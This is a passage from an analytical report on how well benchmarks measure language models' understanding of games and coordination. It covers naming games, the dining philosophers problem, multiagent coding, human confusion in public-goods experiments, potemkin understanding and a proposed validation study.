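The naming game in Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark shows how easily a tester can misread the cause of coordination. In the game, 24 agents meet in random pairs, and each proposes one of ten names. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Bin Tareaf counts a convention as formed when at least 95 per cent of the last 50 meetings produced a match.

Six models reached a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest this rule can detect one. Bin Tareaf had kept the full record for five of them, and in all five, the first twenty meetings all matched on the first name in the list. If the agents had chosen at random, only one meeting in ten would have matched. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the models were retrieving a convention rather than forming one together.

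But every agent saw the names in the same order, and the software filled in the first name whenever it couldn't read an answer. The agents might have shared a preference for a particular name, or they might have picked the first one listed.

Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable answers with a random name. Seven of eight models still reached a convention in every run, but most took roughly 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as before. The five models with full records needed 75 to 129 meetings. The eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached a convention in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long.

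The five models and Gemma 2 still settled on the same names, so position on the list can't fully explain the agreement. They shared a preference for certain names, but it was no longer strong enough to produce instant agreement, so the agents had to adjust to each other. Bin Tareaf concludes that the negotiation was real and that the common list had hidden it. A more cautious reading is that the agents can negotiate when their first choices differ. In the original runs, they agreed from the start and had nothing to negotiate.

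The adjustment needn't involve much thought about the other agents. An agent could help a convention form just by repeating whichever name matched most often in its last five meetings. Bin Tareaf tried a version that rewarded mismatches, and reports that it didn't reverse the finding that conventions form. He counts this as a sign of robustness, but it is also a sign of habit if the agents kept matching when matching lost them points.

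### Five philosophers and five forks

In the Dining Philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on their right at the same moment, they reach a deadlock, in which each holds one fork and waits for another that a neighbour won't release.

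In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the philosophers. In one game from the first version of the study, three copies of GPT-5.2 each decided to take the right fork first, and at least two of them explained this as following a consistent order. A consistent order is a textbook solution, but in that solution the forks are numbered and everyone takes the lower-numbered one first. This prevents deadlock because one philosopher reaches in the opposite direction from the others. The copies recalled part of the solution, but guaranteed a deadlock by all taking the right fork first.

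The first version, from February 2026, presented these failures as a basic limitation of the models. It also reported that messages could make deadlock more frequent. With five philosophers moving at once, GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25 to 65 per cent when they could communicate. However, each message arrived one step late, after its sender had already acted.

In the revised version, Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried several ways of changing the set-up for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often:

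| Set-up, with all philosophers moving at once | Games ending in deadlock |
|---|---|
| Five philosophers, standard prompt | 90% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | close to 0% |
| Prompt to reason about what the others will do | 5% |
| Prompt to vary the timing of grabs at random | 0% |
| Prompt with an order based on each philosopher's number | 0% |
| Ten philosophers, standard prompt | 10% |
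| Five players acting at random | 13% |

Three rounds of messages let the philosophers settle on different plans before anyone moved, but a single round wasn't enough. With three rounds, they ate about four times as many meals per step as with one, though the experiment needed four to five times as many model calls. Longer memory without messages made no detectable difference.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari now blame the rules around the models instead of the models' abilities. The 0 per cent deadlock rates support this only in part, because a philosopher can follow an order from the prompt without working out why it is needed. The prompt to reason about the others is more informative, since it contains no rule about forks. The result suggests that Gemini can take its neighbours into account but usually doesn't unless asked. Each prompt was tested in only 20 games, so a result of 0 per cent is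 compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16 per cent.

Gemini deadlocked nearly seven times as often as the random players because its copies kept making the same choice at the same time. If it had merely been bad at the game, it might have done about as well as they did.

### Agents that share a project

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measures coordination in longer tasks. Groups of up to 80 copies of a Claude model spent 12 hours building a computer game together. Anthropic recorded how many of the agents' proposed changes ended up in the shared program, and how much of each agent's files other agents had written.

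Anthropic needed to measure both how much agents shared files and how many of their changes were accepted, because accepted changes alone would have made agents that avoided each other look like good partners. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but most of their changes conflicted or went unused. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and also got most of its changes accepted.

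In an early run of the same project, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate code branches the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

Similar agents can still divide work usefully when they have a way to organise it. In another experiment, 45 copies of Mythos Preview with a shared forum searched software for security flaws, and some specialised in particular kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws, while agents working alone found 21. Much of that gap arose because the group used about four times as much text and could search more of the code. In the parts of the code that both searched, the group and the lone agents seemed about equally efficient.

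### Is shared habit a kind of coordination?

People's focal points also depend on what they have in common. Two strangers who agree to meet in a city may both go to its most famous station, but only because both know it is famous. Aharon and colleagues found something similar in models. When they asked for the option most culturally relevant to people, agreement among the models rose to the human level or above in both sets of questions. Asking for the option that stood out most to people had little effect. If shared culture is a legitimate part of human coordination, it seems unfair to dismiss models' shared habits as fake coordination.

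This reply is largely right. Drivers keep to one side of the road without thinking about what oncoming drivers believe, and they are still coordinating. A shared habit is often the best way to coordinate, and reasoning about the other player can lead someone to follow it.

Drivers keep to one side of the road out of habit, but they know the habit works only because others share it, so they switch sides in countries where people drive on the other side. Someone whose lucky number is 37 might pick it when choosing alone, but pick 50 or 100 when trying to match a stranger. A player shows an understanding of coordination by recognizing when a habit is shared and doing something else when it isn't.

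By that standard, the results are mixed. GPT-5.6 Luna's copies chose differently from each other when the game rewarded it, and most of the models in the naming game still reached agreement after losing their common list. But GPT-5.2 relied on a convention that it and its copy didn't share, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's philosophers kept reaching for forks at the same time until someone changed the prompt or let them talk.

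A tester could distinguish habit from reasoning by asking a model the same question in four ways: with no partner, with a copy of itself as its partner, with a partner that sees the list in a different order, and with a reward for answering differently from its partner. A model acting only from habit would give much the same answer every time, while a model that understands the situation might give its usual answer when paired with a copy, avoid relying on the order when the lists differ, and look for a role or a coin toss when it needs to answer differently.

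## Can human understanding serve as the standard?

A score means little without something to compare it with, and testers often choose people. They use them in three ways:

- **As a target.** The model should behave as people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* judged its five models this way.
- **As a baseline.** People answer the same questions as the models, as 50 people did in M3-BENCH.
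- **As judges.** People write the questions or check the answers. Two members of Cobben and colleagues' team did this when they sorted stories into games.

Human behaviour is a good standard for a test of understanding only if people understand the games they play, and economists have argued for thirty years about whether they do.

### People who cooperate with computers

Most of the evidence comes from the public goods game. In the version that Bin Tareaf uses in SILICA, four players start each round with 20 points and can put any number of them into a shared pool. Each point in the pool pays 0.4 points to every player. Someone who contributes c points while the others contribute G in total ends the round with

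20 − c + 0.4(c + G) = 20 − 0.6c + 0.4G

points. Every point contributed loses its owner 0.6 points, whatever the others do. Yet people typically contribute about half their points in the first round of such games, and less as the rounds go on.

People who contribute in a public-goods game may do so out of kindness, or because they haven't understood the payoffs. James Andreoni tried to separate the two in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995). In one condition, he paid people according to how their points ranked against other players', so the total payment was fixed. Contributing couldn't make the group richer, and it lowered the contributor's rank. A kind person had no more reason to contribute than a selfish one, so anyone who still contributed was probably confused. Andreoni estimated that about three quarters of people cooperated on average, half of them out of confusion and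 half out of kindness.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban removed kindness as a motive in another way, by having people play with computers whose contributions were fixed in advance. Nobody else gained from a contribution, but people still gave about half as much as in all-human groups.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, applied this idea to "conditional cooperators", who give more when others give more. People divided into the same types when they played with computers, although economists usually take conditional cooperation as a sign of fair-mindedness. About half were conditional cooperators, according to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, even though everyone first had to answer control questions about the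 rules. The conditional cooperators were more likely than the free-riders to misunderstand the game.

If these researchers are right, a human cooperation rate partly measures error, and a model would have to copy the errors to match it. One of them argued in *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016) that people place too much confidence in such games as measures of social preferences. The same researcher thought it more useful to ask when and where people cooperate than to ask who does.

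People who cooperate with a computer may be treating it like a person out of habit, though, rather than because they are confused. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner’s Dilemma*, people who knew that they were playing a computer cooperated about 60 per cent of the time when both sides had contributed equally, which is more than the 47 per cent average across 130 one-shot experiments. In a 30-person pilot for *Impact of Short Social Training on Prosocial Behaviors*, however, cooperation was 28 per cent with humans and 16 per cent with computers, so people seem to distinguish between the two at least some of the time. The rate with computers was a little over half the rate with humans, which is close to what Houser and Kurzban found in a different game.

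### How many people are confused?

Wang and colleagues (2024) rejected this whole account in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Their participants had to answer ten control questions correctly, with feedback, before they could start. Afterwards, only 2.5 per cent of participants in one experiment and 4 per cent in another misunderstood the game by the study's measure.

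Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that 74 per cent of the people in the second experiment failed the question that Burton-Chellew and colleagues had used. The two questions, slightly shortened, are:

- **Wang and colleagues:** The others in your group have contributed 30 in total. How much should you contribute to maximise your own benefit?
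- **Burton-Chellew and colleagues:** If a player wants to maximise their earnings in one round, does the amount they should contribute depend on what the others contribute?

The formula above gives both answers. G only adds a fixed amount to a player's points, so the best contribution is zero whether G is 30 or any other number, and the answer to the second question is no. Someone who answers the first question correctly but gets the second wrong knows what to do in one case but not why. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people believe their contribution can influence what the others give in the same round.

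The second question is a causal question, and the fact that it was so much harder is some support for asking such questions.

Wang and colleagues argued that this question isn't directly relevant to misunderstanding the game, and they found no significant link between people's answers to it and their behaviour. Strømland and colleagues reply that 72 people are too few to detect such a link. They cite an earlier experiment with 2,042 people, in which about 40 per cent failed a question much like Wang and colleagues'. The confused people in that experiment behaved differently from the rest.

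Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), two of the researchers behind that larger experiment, reply separately in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*. They note that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer control questions, so they can't show that better instructions removed the confusion. Their participants also kept contributing when the rest of the group was computerised. In the larger experiment, participants completed a six-item task on what was best for the player and what was best for the group, and made mistakes about both. Confusion also varied with whether the game was framed as giving points to the pool or taking points from it.

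Asking people whether they understood gives a much lower rate of misunderstanding. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 per cent of participants said they hadn't fully understood the task, and excluding them didn't change the results. But people may misunderstand the payoffs without realizing it. The researchers also showed that contributions weren't spread evenly, as they would be if people had chosen at random. This rules out guessing, but a shared misunderstanding would also produce uneven contributions.

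The fall in contributions over time is open to the same dispute. Fair-minded people may stop giving when they see others give less, or people may gradually learn that giving loses them points. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separately controlled whether players could see their own payoffs and whether they could see others' contributions. Contributions fell most when players saw their own payoffs, whether or not they also saw what others gave. This fits the learning explanation better than the fairness one. Most players also said they wanted to make as much money as possible.

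Confusion therefore explains much of human cooperation, but probably not all of it. The measured rate of confusion depends heavily on the question asked. Wang and colleagues' second experiment could support a reported rate of either 4 per cent or 74 per cent.

### The name of the game

People also respond to changes in wording that don't affect the payoffs. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students play a multi-round Prisoner's Dilemma, telling some it was the "Wall Street Game" and others it was the "Community Game". About a third cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game, compared with about two thirds in the Community Game. Advisers familiar with the students had picked those they thought most and least likely to cooperate, but their choices didn't predict who did.

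As with the story about friends, a sensible explanation is that the name suggests what the other player will do, which matters in a repeated game.

But the explanation can't cover every case. Fosgaard and Wengström cite an experiment in which people gave less to computerised groups when the instructions called contributions "donations" instead of "investments". Computers with fixed contributions don't react to labels, so the players could learn nothing about their partners from the wording. It may have changed what they thought the game was, since "investment" suggests that the contributor will make a profit.

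Testers who hold models to the rule that wording shouldn't matter are therefore asking them to do something people don't. The rule is still reasonable for a test of understanding, but its justification comes from game theory, not human behaviour.

### Matching people in the first round but not the last

Bin Tareaf compared models with human data more strictly than most researchers do, fixing a margin for each comparison before running anything. In the public goods game, a model counted as matching people if its average contribution was within 10 percentage points of the human figure, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched people in the first round, and none did in the tenth and last.

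The table shows some of the models, people, and a simple program that contributes more when others do. The last column gives the result of the formula above for a group that contributes the average amount.

| Player | First round | Last round | Points per player in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% | 21.8 |
| Conditional program | 48% | 7% | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% | 26.0 |
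| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% | 25.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 50% | 99% | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% | 20.0 |

Some of the first-round matches with people mean very little. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half its points in the first and last rounds of every run. A program that always printed "10" would do the same, so it would also match people in the first round. Qwen2.5-7B's average contribution was 40 per cent in the first round of every run, at the edge of the margin. The human figure of 50 per cent, by contrast, is an average over people who behave very differently from one another.

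Simple programs matched human behaviour more closely than the language models did. The conditional program's averages are within 10 points of the human figures at both ends. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that learns only from its past payoffs cooperated in 42 per cent of rounds. That is within the range of 20 to 50 per cent that Bin Tareaf took from human experiments, and none of his twelve language models had a cooperation rate in that range. Neither program could predict what a fine would change, so matching human behaviour doesn't require understanding in this report's sense.

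Failing to match people isn't a sign of misunderstanding either. Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B earned about ten points more per round than people do. Qwen3-32B came closest to what game theory predicts for players who care only about their own points, and it failed both comparisons. If human contributions fall because people are learning the payoffs, the contributions of a player who understood the payoffs from the start needn't fall.

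A better target is how behaviour changes when the rules change. In the human experiment that Bin Tareaf uses for comparison, people contributed more when they could pay to punish each other. In SILICA, the same option lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by up to 53 per cent of the starting points. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment and didn't change in the two that never punished anyone. The difference from the human result needs explaining, because the threat of punishment gives even a selfish player a reason to contribute.

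But the human result comes from a single experiment. Bin Tareaf also warns that nearly all his human data come from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. People elsewhere make noticeably different offers in the Ultimatum Game, for example, so a model could differ from these participants and still resemble other people.

### Why a short exam works for people

Giving people and models the same questions avoids some of these problems, because the questions can have right answers that don't depend on what most people do. But the same score may still mean different things for a person and a model.

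*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that we trust exams, which cover only a tiny part of a subject, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*. A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore interpret the concept correctly.

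Suppose, for example, that people misunderstood "dominant action" in only two ways. Some think it means the action with the highest possible payoff, and others think it means the action that never leaves you with less than the other player. We ask them which action is dominant in the Stag Hunt from the first section, where T = 3, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. The first group says hunting stag, because it can pay 5. The second says hunting hare, because a hare hunter either gets 3 to the other player's 0 or ties at 1. Only people who understand the term correctly say "neither", so this single question is a keystone for this imaginary population.

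A language model might also say "neither", because it has read that the Stag Hunt has no dominant action, and then get an unfamiliar table wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only painted fronts. They show that keystone questions are valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways that people can. (It would be enough for models to make no kinds of mistake that people don't.)

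### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins using definitions as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, psychology and game theory, and got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, writing new ones and editing existing ones.

The nine game theory concepts include dominance, Nash equilibrium and zero-sum games. The table gives error rates for concepts that the model had defined correctly. These are the original rates, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues double the classification errors so that random guessing scores 100 per cent.

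| Model | Classifying examples | Writing a game | Editing a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 22% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 | 23.5% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 78% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.5% | 78% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9% | 63% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL | 26.5% | 100% | 51% |

These models could clearly define concepts that they couldn't reliably apply, which is a good reason not to accept a definition as proof of understanding. But the size of the gap is uncertain, especially for writing games. Each model wrote only one game per concept, so GPT-4o's 78 per cent failure rate is seven failures out of nine.

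Some tasks were also hard for reasons that have little to do with the concept. One required a three-by-three table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off) and, in some cases, no repeated numbers. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake on this task.

One printed instruction seems impossible to follow because it requires a symmetric game in which no number appears twice in the two players' combined payoffs. In a symmetric game, both players must get the same payoff for choosing A when the other chooses B, and the same holds for every other pair of choices, so every number has to appear twice. If the automatic checker enforced this instruction, no answer could have passed.

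The checker may have made mistakes in the editing task too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, a page with sample items from the benchmark, includes a game about John and Alexa, who choose whether to dress up for a date. If both dress up, John gets 2 and Alexa gets −3. If both dress down, each gets 5, and if they dress differently, each gets −10. The task is to make the game symmetric. GPT-4o changed the payoffs for both dressing up to 3 each, and the page marks its answer correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed them to 2 each, which also makes the game symmetric, but the page marks its answer incorrect, perhaps because the checker couldn't parse the answer's format.

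In another experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues, which needs no human answers, a model writes examples and non-examples of a concept and later classifies them. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself in 52 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 44 per cent, with the doubling removed. o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so in 1 per cent. These models are all old now, and the last figure suggests that training in reasoning removes some of the incoherence. Consistency is a weak test, however, because a model can be consistently wrong.

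### Do people have potemkins too?

The theory depends on a claim about people that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test. The online post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them, and complains that there is no human baseline. It also says the researchers inflated their results by doubling them. They explain the scaling and apply it only where guessing gets half the answers right, so this accusation goes too far. The post also halves the error rates for writing and editing, making them look smaller than they were.

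Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They added classification questions to the keystone, so that a model had to define a concept and apply it correctly several times. Performance on further questions improved only modestly. To show that the tasks weren't too hard, they gave examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they chose those examples for that purpose, so we can't use them to estimate how often people would fail.

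In Wang and colleagues' public goods experiments, participants passed ten control questions, but about three quarters of them then got another basic question about the same game wrong. We would call this a potemkin in a model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the participants received feedback and could keep trying until they passed. Still, the result shows that a quiz that looks thorough may not be a keystone even for people.

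A human baseline therefore has to come from people who answer the same questions as the model, with the same instructions and number of attempts. The tester should also compare the mistakes. If a person and a model both score 80 per cent, but the person fails every question about repetition while the model's errors change whenever the numbers do, they don't have the same understanding. The person's errors come from one gap that a teacher could fill, whereas the model's errors don't help the tester predict what it will get wrong next.

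### When people write and check the scenarios

A computer can solve a payoff table, but someone still has to decide whether a story fits it. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) found this difficult in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*. They wanted a large set of stories with the structure of particular games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and hired people online to write some of them.

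Numerical payoffs made it difficult to write stories, so Chan and colleagues asked the writers to explain why three statements were true:

1. Both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. Each side prefers to defect, whatever the other does.
3. When one side gains by defecting, the other side loses.

Even with this help and several rounds of revised instructions, Chan and colleagues rejected 34 of the 80 Prisoner's Dilemmas. Many of the rejected ones were really Chicken or the Stag Hunt. More than half of the accepted ones needed changes to at least 30 per cent of the text.

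One accepted story shows how easily a game can change. The east and west coasts of the United States are in a civil war. If only one coast attacks, it takes over the other. If both attack, the states in between unite and go to war with both. The second statement requires that a coast facing an attack would rather attack too. But readers can't tell from the story whether losing to the other coast is worse than fighting both that coast and the middle states. If losing is worse, the story is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If fighting everyone is worse, it is Chicken, and the right answer to a question about the story changes.

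Chan and colleagues also had text-davinci-002, a model from 2022, write 400 Prisoner's Dilemmas. Three paid contractors answered questions to check each story, and they rejected 264. Chan and colleagues then answered the same questions themselves for 20 of the stories. They disagreed with the contractors' majority on at least one question in 85 per cent of them, compared with about 30 per cent for the simpler games. They call this a false positive rate, but it counts any disagreement, however minor. The contractors each worked for 60 hours and received regular feedback, so lack of effort or practice is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

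People with more training seem to do better, since the two members of Cobben and colleagues' team agreed on 26 of 30 stories. Today's models are also much better at naming games than text-davinci-002 was at writing them. But if a model checks the stories used to test models, its mistakes could enter the answer key and make wrong answers look right. It is safest for at least two game theorists to write down each story's payoff order independently and for the tester to discard any story on which they disagree.

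### Ratings without a right answer

Some questions have no calculable answer, such as whether a small fine would make real parents collect their children on time. This problem arises throughout *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which aims to measure how well models reason about philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI. The index combines three benchmarks, each with its own way of checking answers.

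LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index and contains 1,461 arguments against various positions. Models rate how good each argument is and are scored on how closely they agree with human experts who follow detailed criteria. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, and other researchers independently rated some. For about 50 arguments, four to six people gave separate ratings and then discussed them for seven to eight hours in total, or around nine minutes per argument.

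Cooper and colleagues report that the experts agreed with each other much more than they agreed with models. They also used the experts' remaining disagreement to estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 out of 100, because human ratings contain some noise. Few testers publish such a ceiling, and without one a reader might mistake a score of 80 for serious weakness when it is close to the best possible.

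This is a careful way to show the ratings are reliable, but experts can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they work together and share a background. For most of the arguments, a high LMCA score means the model's ratings are close to Cooper's. Ratings from philosophers who reject the group's usual assumptions would show how much of the agreement comes from the arguments themselves.

The second benchmark, ACCoRD, avoids human ratings by checking whether a model's answers are consistent. For instance, a model shouldn't give a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone. Breaking this rule is a clear mistake, but a program that answers "50 per cent" to everything never breaks it.

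DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many of them about interactions with copies or near-copies. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and Cooper checked every one. These questions have right answers, and Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of them correctly. A further 130 questions, which don't count towards the score, measure a model's preferences where decision theorists disagree. Keeping the two sets apart distinguishes understanding from disposition much more clearly than a cooperation rate can.

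The index weights its three parts at 60, 20 and 20 per cent, so its estimated ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Cooper and colleagues don't report whether models with higher scores do better conceptual research, the ability they hope to improve.

### A study to validate the questions

This kind of evidence is often missing. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. They found that very few of the benchmarks measured abilities rigorously.

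The validation study outlined here for causal and prerequisite questions is this report's own proposal, and nobody has carried it out. Three groups would answer the questions: game theorists, practitioners such as mediators and managers of fishing cooperatives, and novices with no training or relevant experience.

| Step | Result that would support the test | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
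| Game theorists answer first | They agree with the calculated answers | The question is ambiguous, or the calculation leaves something out |
| Compare the groups | Theorists beat novices on all kinds of question, and practitioners beat novices on questions in plain words | Ordinary common sense is enough, or the test rewards vocabulary |
| Compare with other measures | Scores rise with skill at predicting other players' moves, and less with arithmetic and reading | The test mostly measures arithmetic or reading |
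| Play new games | People with higher scores play better, even among those who are equally good at arithmetic | People don't use what they know, or the games require something else |

The practitioners matter because game theorists would do well on almost any test full of game theory. Suppose the manager of a fishing cooperative knows from experience that members stop obeying catch limits when they can't see each other's landings. If she does no better than a novice when we ask about this in everyday language, the questions probably don't measure the kind of understanding that matters outside a classroom.

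In the new games, people would play against programs and receive money for their points. The instructions would state that nobody else gains or loses. This removes most reasons for kindness, so a person who still contributes to the public good has probably misunderstood the game, though a few may treat the programs as people. Cooperating should earn a player more money in some of the games but not in others, because otherwise people could again do well by habit.

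The study also has to be large enough. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation between test scores and play, it needs about 85 people if the correlation is 0.3 and about 194 if it is 0.2. A smaller study that found no link, like Wang and colleagues' comparison with 72 people, would not settle whether one exists.

Passing all four steps would validate the test only for people. Models may make mistakes that no person makes, so the tester has to repeat the last two steps with models. The models should come from several companies, because ten versions of one model share much of their training, so they don't count as ten separate cases.

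The most useful comparison is between people and models with the same test score. Suppose that people who score 90 per cent find the best move in 85 per cent of the new games, while models with that score find it in only 60 per cent. The test would still be a fair measure of human understanding, but a tester who interpreted a model's 90 per cent the same way would greatly overestimate how well the model would play the new games.
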